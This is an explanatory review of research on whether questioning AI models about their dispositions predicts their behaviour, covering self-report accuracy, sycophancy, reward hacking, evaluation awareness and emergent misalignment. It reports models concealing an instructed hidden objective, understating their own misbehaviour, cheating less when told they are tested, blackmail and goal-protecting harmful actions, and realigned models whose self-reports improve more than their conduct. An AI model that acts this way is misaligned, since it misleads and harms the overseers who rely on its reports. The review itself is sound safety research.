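# What Questioning an AI Model Can Reveal About Its Dangerous Dispositions

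## What does it mean to interview a model about its dispositions?

Interviewing a language model about its dispositions means asking it, in ordinary words, how it tends to behave. An evaluator worried about sabotage might ask the model to imagine learning, halfway through a task, that a newer system will replace it next week, and then ask whether it would spoil the work to prevent this. If the model says it would not, the evaluator has to decide how far to believe it. That is harder than asking the question, and employers and security services have faced the same problem with people for decades.

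A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions have never arisen. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, a model may tend to sabotage tasks when threatened with replacement even if nobody has ever threatened it, so the absence of past sabotage does not rule out the tendency. Having a disposition does not imply having feelings or awareness. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which lets them set aside the question of consciousness. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they had picked, because merely stating a preference has no consequences for the model.

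Instead of asking a model how it would behave, developers can set up the situation and watch, and they often do. But Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that such tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet. Coverage is worst for long tasks that involve tools or several parties, which are expensive to build and hard to measure faithfully. A developer who cannot stage a month of unsupervised work therefore has reason to want the model's self-report, its own account of how it would behave.

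### How a model comes to have an answer

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, which includes novels about murderous computers, research papers on deceptive models, and company statements about how an assistant behaves. After this stage, the model can already continue an interview with an AI, as it can with other kinds of character. Post-training then rewards some answers over others until the model responds dependably as one particular assistant. An assistant that announced plans to sabotage its users' work would presumably score badly, so post-training pushes the model to deny such plans, whatever it would actually do. Neither stage, in its basic form, compares the model's statements about itself with its behaviour.

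Both stages seem to leave traces in real interviews. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes from the system card, the report that Anthropic published alongside its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Some of the model's interview answers about its welfare repeated text available on the internet almost word for word. Researchers also asked the model about its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants the model to have. The model endorsed the document overall, but in every response it added that nobody should trust the endorsement, because Anthropic had trained it on the document.

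That disclaimer may come from the model's training data rather than from insight into itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that in automated interviews the model noted in 93.9% of responses that it might be answering positively only because of its training, and in 89.8% that it lacks strong powers of introspection. Anthropic does not attribute the worry about training to advanced self-awareness, and suggests that the training data may contain discussion of how training could invalidate a model's self-reports. If so, the hedge is a product of training, like the answer it qualifies, and an evaluator learns little from its presence.

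### Three kinds of question

To answer the sabotage question, the model must predict what it would do. An evaluator can sometimes check that prediction by staging the situation.

Asking what the model did is different, because the action is over and there is usually a log of it. The log is often in the model's context, the text it processes before each reply, so an honest answer depends more on reading the log than on self-knowledge. Explaining why it did something takes more than the log. Breunig thinks "why did you do that?" is a good question to ask a coding model, because the reply will often reveal a stray bit of context from hundreds of lines earlier. He also warns that a model facing an annoyed user will almost always apologise, even when its choice was a good one. Such an apology can be a false confession, in which a model admits to something that is not true of it.

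Evaluators can also ask about the model's traits, such as whether it is honest or loyal to its developer. Good answers to these questions would be the most useful, because a trait covers many situations, but they are also the hardest to check. To test the answer to "Are you honest?", an evaluator must first decide which behaviour to measure, such as how often the model claims to have finished a task when it hasn't. Some questions of this kind, such as whether the model is conscious, have no agreed test.

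Accuracy on one kind of question does not imply accuracy on the others. For example, a model given the log may correctly report that it deleted a file but be unable to predict how often it would delete such files in future.

### Three reasons for a wrong answer

Suppose a model answers that it would not sabotage a task, and later it does. It may have been unable to predict this because nothing in its training gave it a reliable picture of its own behaviour under threat of replacement, so it gave the answer a typical AI assistant would give. Pressing such a model harder would not help, and might produce a false confession. A fuller description of the situation, a record of the model's past behaviour, or training in predicting its own behaviour could help. Otherwise, the evaluator has to go back to observing what the model does.

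A model may also have some usable information about itself but give an answer that makes it look better. Blandfort and Pawar found this kind of bias by changing only the subject of the question. When they asked about "you", models gave rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they asked about capable AI agents in general. To counter this, an evaluator can ask about AI agents in general, or ask which of two situations is riskier, so that the model need not give an incriminating figure about itself. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) suspect a related effect, that training may make models more averse to describing themselves as "harmful" or "unsafe" than as "non-compliant".

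The third possibility is concealment, where the model has access to the relevant fact but denies it. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a hidden objective in its instructions, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep the objective confidential. When they asked it directly, the model never admitted to having one. Rewording the question does little against this kind of denial. The evaluator needs to change what the model stands to gain or lose by answering, train it to admit such things, or find evidence that doesn't depend on its answers, either from logs or from a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

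Some people doubt that language models can be said to conceal anything. Martin and Mercer (2025) argue in *I'm Sorry Dave* that these models are closer to bullshitters than to liars, since they neither know nor care whether a statement is true. That may be right about models' inner lives, but it matters less for testing, because an evaluator can establish, without settling whether GPT-4.1 meant to deceive, that it had the objective in its context and denied having it. GPT-4.1 had been instructed to conceal the objective, so the experiment shows that a model can do this, but not how often one would without being told to.

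### How to score the answers

To show that a model's answers predict its behaviour, an evaluator needs a criterion, which is a separate measurement of that behaviour. For example, Blandfort and Pawar tested sycophancy, the tendency to cave in to users. Using exam questions in many subjects, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user pushed back. These rates were the criterion. They then asked the model how often it would cave in each subject. Predictive validity is how closely the model's answers match the measured rates. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, r, which runs from -1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect straight-line relation). Meta's Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% for every subject. Identical answers cannot rank the subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar score the correlation as zero.

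Research on job applicants usually calculates r across people, to see whether those with higher test scores behave better. The sycophancy test calculates it across situations for a single model. A developer could use a high value to predict where that model is likely to misbehave, but not to identify which of several models is dangerous. r also doesn't detect uniform understatement. A model that reported exactly half its true rate in every subject would score a perfect 1, so evaluators also need to look at the size of the errors.

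Correlations are hard to picture, and there is a useful conversion into odds. Take two normally distributed quantities with correlation r, and pick a case that is above the median on the first. The probability that it is also above the median on the second is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula follows from geometry. With both quantities on a standard scale, the second equals r times the first plus an independent remainder. If we plot each case with the first quantity on one axis and the remainder, rescaled to the same spread, on the other, the cases scatter evenly in all directions around the centre. Cases above the median on the first quantity lie in one half of the plane, and cases above the median on the second lie in another half, rotated by arccos(r) from the first. The two halves overlap in a wedge of angle π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing this by π, the angle of a half-plane, gives the formula.

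| Correlation r | Chance of being above the median on the second quantity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 51% |
| 0.24 | 58% |
| 0.42 | 64% |
| 0.90 | 86% |

Blandfort and Pawar's average for plain self-reports across nine evaluations was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to 0.24. By the table's conversion, the plain self-report does about one percentage point better than a coin toss. The conversion is a rule of thumb, because real rates of misbehaviour often bunch near zero and are not normally distributed.

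Many interview questions have only two possible answers, and evaluators can score these with other measures. Suppose an evaluator questions 20 models that have a hidden objective and 20 that do not. If 12 of the first group admit it, the question has a sensitivity of 0.6, the share of models with a hidden objective that it identifies. If 18 of the second group correctly deny it, the specificity is 0.9, the share of models without one that it clears. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, here 0.75, and chance is 0.5. If every model denied having a hidden objective, specificity would be 1 and sensitivity 0, so balanced accuracy would be no better than chance. Li and colleagues use recall, which is another name for sensitivity, and precision, the share of admissions that are true. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision depends directly on the base rate, the share of tested models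 that have the trait.

### Where developers use interviews now

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed interviews. For Mythos 5.1, another Claude model conducted about 25 interviews on each of 41 questions, varying its persona and follow-ups. The questions covered topics such as consciousness, autonomy and retirement. Where a question touched on a potentially negative side of the model's situation, the model rated its sentiment, averaging 4.41 on a scale of 1 to 7. Ratings differed by only 0.69 points between interviewers who led in a positive direction and those who led in a negative one. An AI judge scored the consistency of the model's positions at 7.53 out of 10. Anthropic also questions intermediate versions of the model during post-training, and one question is whether there is anything the model would be reluctant to say honestly. The consistency score and the small effect of leading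 questions show that the answers are stable. Answers must be stable to predict behavior, but stability is far from sufficient, since a model can give the same wrong answer in all 25 interviews.

These interviews belong to Anthropic's assessment of the model's welfare. To check for deception, sabotage and similar dangers, the company's alignment assessment relies on behavioural tests, analysis of the model's internals, a review of training data and monitoring of the model's use inside the company. Direct questions play a larger part in auditing research. Li and colleagues use the term interrogation for systematically questioning a model about itself after it has carried out a task. They say researchers had already done this informally to measure evaluation awareness (whether a model recognises that it is being tested), look for backdoors (hidden behaviours activated by a trigger) and investigate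 sabotage. In the sabotage case, OpenAI's o1 mostly stuck to its denials. Li and colleagues still expect interrogation to become more formal and more central to audits as models get better at introspection.

### What evidence on people can contribute

Evidence about people is relevant because interviewers have faced the same problem with them for much longer. Job applicants and candidates for security clearances describe their own tendencies to someone who can reward or punish them for the answer, and researchers have sometimes been able to compare the answers with later conduct. Martin and Mercer argue that personnel security, the practice of protecting an organisation from its own trusted staff, has concepts that apply to AI systems with access to valuable things. They concede that many of its customs rest on thin evidence, and they warn against careless anthropomorphism. They also observe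 that people lack full insight into their own actions and may sincerely give explanations that do not match the real causes. People in interviews may therefore not know the true answer, may slant it or may hide it, even if the mechanisms are quite different from those in models.

Interviewing a model differs from interviewing a job applicant in several ways, mostly to the evaluator's advantage. An evaluator can routinely repeat an interview with one word changed and the model's memory of the first attempt erased, which is impossible with an applicant. For example, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Claude Fable 5.2 through a task designed to tempt it into cheating, with and without a line stating that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%, but only from 57% to 53% for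 the earlier Fable 5.1. These results are quick and tentative, and come from a single task.

Evaluators can also examine a model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43% of transcripts from an automated behavioural audit, readouts of this activity linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figure depends on an AI judge's interpretation of the readouts, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

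The drawback of copying is that a thousand interviews with copies of one model still cover only one subject. Studies of job applicants can draw on many people with separate histories, so a pattern among them gives some reason to expect the same of the next applicant. Blandfort and Pawar's whole comparison rests on 12 entries from six developers, and some of those entries are the same model with and without extra reasoning.

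## Does what a model says it would do predict what it does?

A model's answers to general questions about what it would do hardly predict what it does, judging by the correlation of 0.04 that Blandfort and Pawar found. Other researchers report a much closer link, in one case an almost perfect one. The researchers asked different questions in different settings and counted different things as behaviour, which explains much of the disagreement.

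### Nine evaluations, fifteen predictors

One of the nine evaluations tests for demographic bias in decisions about loans, jobs and parole. Five others measure factual knowledge, sycophancy, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools under pressure, and reward hacking, which here means picking an exam answer that carries more points even though the model believes it is wrong. Two use a simulated airline help desk where the user keeps demanding something that company policy forbids, and measure how often the model breaks the policy and how often it passes the user on to a human. The last is a set of scenarios from Anthropic in which a model can blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die to protect its goal.

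Each evaluation consists of conditions, each with a measured rate. In the sycophancy test, a condition is one exam subject with 20 questions. If Llama-3.3-70B gets 15 of them right and then abandons 6 of those answers when the user pushes back, its rate for that subject is 40%. Every prediction method is meant to come close to that rate, or at least to rank the subject correctly among the others.

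The simplest method is to give Llama only a description of the situation and ask how often it would cave. Llama answered 0% for every subject. For the one subject that Blandfort and Pawar work through, it also answered 0% when asked about a capable AI assistant. A second method is to show Llama each exam question together with the user's pushback, ask for a prediction on that item, and average the predictions. A third is to average the rates at which other models caved in that subject, without asking Llama. Across subjects, the other models' average predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama's item-by-item predictions did, with a correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.20.

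The remaining methods vary what the predictor knows, whom the question is about and what form the answer takes. Some give the model measurements of its own behaviour under other conditions, or give them to another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to analyse. Some have the predictor choose which of two situations is more likely to trigger the behaviour. Two generate similar scenarios and observe what the model does in them, without asking any questions.

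Blandfort and Pawar used some of the conditions to choose each method's settings, wrote down what they expected, and then scored the methods once on the rest. They also estimated how well a perfect predictor could do given the noise in the measured rates, and dropped cases where the behaviour was too noisy or varied too little to rank. Otherwise, a low correlation might only mean that they had measured the behaviour badly.

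| What the prediction rests on | Average r | Chance that a case above the median on the prediction is above it in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation, question about "you" | 0.04 | 51% |
| Same description, question about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 55% |
| The model's own record on other conditions | 0.19 | 56% |
| Choice between two described situations | 0.22 | 57% |
| Exact test items, question about "you" | 0.24 | 58% |
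| Exact test items, question about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 59% |
| Exact test items, other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 61% |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 68% |

More information clearly helps, but even with the exact items, the median prediction reaches only 27% of the maximum possible given the noise. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is too small to show that the generic-agent question is better. It does show that asking about a generic agent instead of the model itself makes the predictions little or no worse, which is odd if the model was using knowledge of itself to answer.

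Watching the model in newly generated scenarios did no better on average (0.14), although it required the most resources. But for blackmail, leaking and lethal action, the most alarming behaviours in the suite, it reached 0.56 and beat every form of asking, even though the new scenarios only roughly imitated the original situations.

### A description of AI assistants in general

If a model had private knowledge of its own tendencies, its answers should fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's item-by-item answers with the behaviour of every model. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of the others. Given a model's measured history, the outside analyst predicted its remaining behaviour better (0.28) than the model itself did (0.19).

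Their explanation is that models have learned a description of how AI assistants behave from text about AI assistants, and repeat it in the first person. That would explain why a model's answers are stable when it is asked again, and why answers are similar across models and about equally accurate for all of them.

One might object that there was nothing else to know. If all models cave on the same subjects, a generic answer is the correct answer. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behaviour is peculiar to the individual model, as

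1 − (r_pool / c)²,

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that the noise permits. A squared correlation gives the share of variation that one quantity accounts for in another, so subtracting it from 1 leaves the share that other models' behaviour does not account for. If r_pool were 0.6 and c were 0.9, for example, the model-specific share would be 1 − (0.67)², or about 0.56.

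The share is about 0.04 for factual knowledge and about 0.10 for reward hacking, so the objection holds for both. These evaluations are also a large part of why the average for other models' behaviour is as high as 0.53. For breaking airline policy, the share is about 0.97. Other models' behaviour doesn't help predict what a model does there (−0.09), so self-knowledge would be most useful. Yet plain self-report scored 0.01 and item-by-item prediction 0.11. Each of those correlations is rough because it rests on only seven conditions per model, but they show no sign of hidden self-knowledge.

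After controlling for other models' behaviour, models' item-by-item predictions still correlated weakly with their own behaviour (a partial correlation of 0.12), mostly on demographic bias and sycophancy. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, or it could equally reflect careful reading of the items that picks up details the other models' average misses.

Larger models did not give detectably better self-reports. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the self-reports of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro beat those of six smaller models by 0.02 (95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17), which is only weak evidence that size has no effect. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to give somewhat better self-reports (r = 0.48), but twelve entries are too few to distinguish this trend from chance. The larger models were noticeably better at predicting the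 behavior of AI assistants in general, including the smaller models.

### The favourable shift

Naming the model did change the level of the answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models gave rates for "you" that were on average 0.15 lower than their rates for AI agents in general. The gap shrank to 0.09 when they saw the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they gave higher rates for themselves, and on demographic bias, which the test scores as a difference with no flattering direction, the gap disappeared. So the models were not simply giving low numbers about themselves on every evaluation.

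In a follow-up with the six smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the final question. When the question was about "you", 72% of the answers were exactly 0, compared with 49% when it was about agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models tend to answer "would you" with a statement of policy and the general question with an estimate of frequency. If so, a model that answers 0 is telling the evaluator how it ought to act, and may not be trying to forecast anything. An evaluator who takes the 0 as a forecast is still misled.

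Explaining the test more fully made predictions less accurate when the behaviour would reflect badly on the model. When the description specified that reward hacking meant picking a wrong answer for points, the average prediction from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 75% to 0%.

On bare descriptions, answers about a generic agent had an average error of 0.27, slightly more than the 0.25 for self-reports (answers about "you"), so they can't be taken as the true rate. The two kinds of answer differed most on reward hacking, by 0.32. There, the self-reports were nearly right on average and the generic answers were 0.31 too high. The generic answers were closer for lying under pressure and for the blackmail scenarios, understating the rate by 0.19 and 0.17, while self-reports understated it by 0.34 and 0.33. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after they had seen the test results,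 and call it descriptive.

A similar pattern appears in economic games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences estimated from dedicated questioning put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment than preferences inferred from the same models' strategic choices. One would expect a well-trained assistant to profess generosity and concern for the environment.

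The correlations exclude nine combinations of model and evaluation because the model never misbehaved in any condition. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, for instance, took none of the harmful actions in the blackmail scenarios. If such a model says it would never blackmail anyone, it has answered correctly, but the correlations can't reflect this because its rate of misbehaviour is constant, which leaves no differences to rank. The experimenters also couldn't tell whether these models were safe or had recognised a public test.

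The experimenters also can't fully tell whether a model doesn't know what it would do or is strategically misreporting it. They tried a survey technique in which the model reports only how many items on a list it would do, so it never admits to any particular one. The answers didn't predict the model's behavior, which somewhat favors the first explanation, but they tested this only on smaller models.

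### Preferences that shape advice more than effort

A developer might take a less direct approach and infer how a model will act from its preferences. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show in their choices. Models do have revealed preferences. When Wang and colleagues had models choose tasks and then carry them out, the models avoided tedious work and questions where an honest reply would be unwelcome. Whether models act on their stated preferences depends heavily on the kind of behavior involved.

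*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is a study of five models from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Each model chose between pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients. The rankings derived from these choices agreed closely with the order the models gave when asked to rank recipients directly (rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.92). In separate queries, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give to, and the models' advice followed their preferences very closely (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). The models were also more likely to refuse to give advice about recipients they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

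These are the strongest links reported here between words and behaviour in separate conversations, but advice about whom to fund is close to the preference question reworded. The result shows that the preferences are stable and affect the advice given to users who never asked about them. A harder test is whether the model works better for a cause it likes. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no effect. In the clearest case, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%. They found no effect on longer tasks with tools, though with ten recipients and five runs per task they could have missed a small one.

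In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested the same question on writing tasks, where quality can vary more. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries or the adoption of different policies, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting with 94.4% accuracy, so the preferences were coherent. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Three AI judges compared pairs of texts, one written for an outcome the model ranked high and the other for an outcome it ranked low, without knowing which was which.

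The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with an interval that includes 50%. Models could write better when prompted to. Telling them that the competition was important and that they needed to do well produced a win rate of 76.8%, and calling them "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" produced one of 61.2%.

The models seem to have taken the imaginary sponsor seriously, because they wrote worse when it would fund something plainly harmful. Those texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no cause attached, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. A fictional consequence can therefore lower the quality of a model's work, at least when it involves something that developers have probably trained the model to avoid. An ordinary preference for one country or policy over another had no such effect.

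Slama and colleagues suggest that these null results may occur because training for helpfulness overrides preferences when someone needs a task done. If so, the preferences could still affect behavior where that training is weaker. Another possibility is that the preferences are shallow associations that produce consistent rankings and little else. *Value Leakage* (2026) gives some support to the first explanation. It reports that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the donation.

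None of these experimenters asked the models to predict their own effort. A model's preference for one outcome over another did not predict that it would work harder for that outcome, but a direct forecast from the model might have done better or worse. An evaluator who finds that a model ranks outcomes in an alarming way has learned something about the advice it will give, but rather little about whether it would sabotage a task, which Slama and colleagues did not measure.

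### How the answer format changes the result

Some of the gap between stated and revealed preferences comes from which answers the questionnaire allows. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, such as truthfulness or privacy, and compared the resulting ranking of 16 values with the models' choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. The match varied widely from model to model when the models had to pick a side in both parts. It improved markedly when they could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

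This happened because the ranking used only decisive answers. When models could answer the abstract questions neutrally, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time, so forcing them to choose had filled the ranking with weak preferences. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because so few decisive choices remained. The same models can therefore look consistent or incoherent depending on which questions allow neutral answers.

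Even the "revealed" choices here were answers to written dilemmas, and the models didn't have to act on them. Such choices also shift easily. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a dating scenario in which changing the person choosing from a man to a woman moved the model's preference from a physically attractive partner to a financially successful one. A general principle stated once will not capture that kind of shift. Giving models their own stated principles to follow doesn't reliably make their choices match those principles either. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas, the match often got worse, and consistently so for Anthropic's Claude models.

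### Specific questions, and answers the model can still see

Broad questions predict people's behavior poorly too. Personality traits rarely correlate with particular acts above about 0.20, whereas intentions to perform a specific act correlate with doing it at about 0.47 (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, 2026). The same group's earlier paper, *The Personality Illusion* (2025), found that models produce coherent personality profiles that fail to predict their choices. But it used the Big Five, the standard set of broad traits such as conscientiousness and agreeableness, and put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. Either feature could have hidden a real link between the models' answers and their choices.

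The new study tested 11 models on a card game about risk, a sycophancy task, an honesty task about reporting confidence, and a test of implicit bias, meaning stereotyped associations. While a Big Five item asks whether the model sees itself as cautious, the study's new questions asked whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in this card game. Neither the questionnaire nor the task told the model to be consistent.

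When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior across the first three tasks. The best Big Five trait for each task had a correlation of 0.06 or 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because both sets of questions shared a conversation with the task, their wording must account for the difference.

The 0.40 average excludes implicit bias, where models that declared a stronger intention to be unbiased tended to give more stereotyped responses (−0.59). Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted this reversal from research on people, so excluding it is fair when testing their theory. For an evaluator, though, it is the most worrying of the four results, because the models whose answers sounded best tended to behave worst. Individual models also differed widely from the average, ranging from 0.75 for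 Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Then they moved the task to a fresh conversation.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The models' answers about sycophancy stayed fairly stable between the two arrangements (0.59), but their behaviour didn't (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had been shaping the behaviour, because a model that has just discussed a way of acting tends to adopt it. Only two of the 11 models kept a reliably positive link between their answers and their behaviour across conversations. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports more consistent but didn't restore the link.

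The match was even closer in a study where the model answered immediately before acting. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 252 conflicts in which it had to either do something harmful or lose its goal. The model first chose an option by giving a single letter, then acted by calling one of two tools. To see what follows each choice, the researchers also wrote the letter into the transcript themselves. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the letter for the harmful option, and about 3% of the time after the letter for refusing.

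If w is the probability that the model picks the harmful letter, the probability of a harmful action is 0.034(1 − w) + 0.981w, or 0.034 + 0.947w, which is close to w. But the model followed letters it had not chosen just as it followed its own, so the visible answer was steering the action. The choice therefore predicts the next step very well, but this isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

The match between answers and actions weakened as the two situations became less alike. Jaipersaud and Creager embedded 94 of the conflicts in fuller stories. When the model chose between two labels, it picked the harmful one with an average probability of 0.375. When it had to act in the same stories by calling one of five tools, it took the harmful action 73.8% of the time. An evaluator relying on the multiple-choice version would have expected about half as many harmful actions as the model took.

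The researchers then turned the stories into a simulated mailbox. When the relevant messages were already open and the harmful option was spelled out, 45.3% of runs ended in harm. The rate fell to 25.4% when the model had to work out the option itself, and to 2.8% when it also had to find the messages. In that last condition, however, 84% of runs ended with neither harm nor refusal, so the low rate doesn't show that the model usually refused. Of the runs that did reach a decision, a little over one in six ended in harm. These results come from one fairly small model in invented situations and are weak evidence about other systems, but any evaluator can make the same mistake of counting an unfinished task as a refusal.

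A model's answer best predicts what it does when the question names a specific behaviour, the model answers in the context where it will act, and little happens in between. The evidence is strongest for specificity, which holds up in experiments as different as those of Blandfort and Pawar and those of Kocielnik and colleagues. The benefit of context is harder to interpret, because some of it comes from the answer influencing the act. None of these experiments directly varied the time between answer and act, and for a model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations, time alone changes nothing. But a long task adds new material, such as messages, tool results and discoveries, and the mailbox runs suggest how far this can move a model from its first answer.

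An evaluator can ask a model detailed questions about whether it would commit sabotage during a month of unsupervised work, but can't recreate that month for the model. Asking the model at the moment of decision would match the real situation more closely, but might change the decision. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend that safety tests meant to predict behaviour in deployment ask the question and measure the behaviour in separate conversations, although most of the correlations they found between models' answers and behaviour disappeared when they did this.

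## Can a model report a harmful tendency it acquired in training?

Some models trained to behave badly readily report it when asked, even in a new conversation with no examples of the behaviour. This looks like the self-knowledge that Blandfort and Pawar could not find. The idea that models might have it came from simpler experiments on whether a model can predict its own next reply.

### Predicting a single reply

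In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. They asked models, for example, what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be, or whether they would pick the option that brings in more money. Before any extra training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained Llama 70B on correct answers about its own replies, and trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. On tasks that neither had been trained on, Llama correctly predicted its own replies 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's only 31.8%. With the roles swapped, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

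If the training examples had contained everything useful, the stronger model should have done at least as well as Llama. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its reply by starting to work it out internally. In a second experiment, they trained GPT-4o to reply more like a Claude model, without training it on any new questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

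*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that this kind of advantage in self-prediction could come from inherent differences between two models. Swapping the roles shows that neither model is simply the better predictor, but a network may still learn its own habits more easily than another network's.

The advantage also disappeared where it would have been most useful, in predicting whether Llama would give in to a user who asked "Are you sure?" GPT-4o predicted this slightly better (76.5%) than Llama did (74.5%). The models also could not predict features of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. This fits the proposed mechanism, since a model can hardly work out a whole review before writing its first word.

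### Describing a habit that no training text named

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in certain ways, but not to describe that behaviour, and then asked the models about it. One model learned to prefer a gamble to a smaller guaranteed reward, another learned to write insecure code, and a third played a game in which it had to get the user to say a particular word without saying the word itself. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated these three set-ups in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

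The researchers then asked whether the model preferred risk or safety, how secure its code was, or which word it wanted the user to say. The training examples showed the behaviour without naming it, so a correct answer seemed to require the model to draw a conclusion about itself. In the repeat, all the answers about risk counted as self-aware, as did 85% of those about code and 56% to 66% of those about the word game.

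Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same answers by adding one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Vectors from the risk experiment had little effect on questions about code, where only about 20% of answers counted as self-aware, so the researchers had not found a general ability of the model to observe itself. A simpler explanation may be that the training pushes a model towards risk as a theme, so that it picks the gamble and also answers "risk" when asked what it prefers. The answer would be right even though the model had not examined its own choices. An evaluator could still use the answer, as long as training changes the behaviour and the description together.

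### Fifteen models, from harmless to harmful

The strongest evidence that a model's self-reports change along with its behavior comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) studied three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers trained one copy of each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. To realign the six resulting models, they trained each one again on the same kind of material, this time with correct answers or secure code. This gave 15 models, counting the three originals and the six models before realignment.

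The harmfulness test used 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. Each model answered each prompt ten times, a GPT-4.1 judge scored the answers, and only the most harmful of the ten counted. For intentions, the models chose between two courses of action, such as avoiding harm or accepting it when it served their goals. For self-assessment, they said whether they were harmless or harmful in four ways: with a word, with a number, by rating a statement, and by replying in one of two languages, after the prompt had assigned one to harmless agents and the other to harmful agents. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the three model sizes.

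| Models | Measured harmfulness | Stated harmful intentions | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Trained on wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Trivia models, realigned | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Code models, realigned | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 models, the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, was 0.90 between stated intentions and measured harmfulness. It was 0.89 between stated intentions and self-assessment, and 0.79 between self-assessment and measured harmfulness. So when training made a model much more harmful, its answers about itself usually changed too.

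After realignment, though, the models' answers improved much more than their behaviour. The smallest trivia model's harmfulness fell only from 0.73 to 0.60, while its stated harmful intentions fell from 0.82 to 0.03. A developer who checked the realignment by asking the model about its intentions would have thought it had worked.

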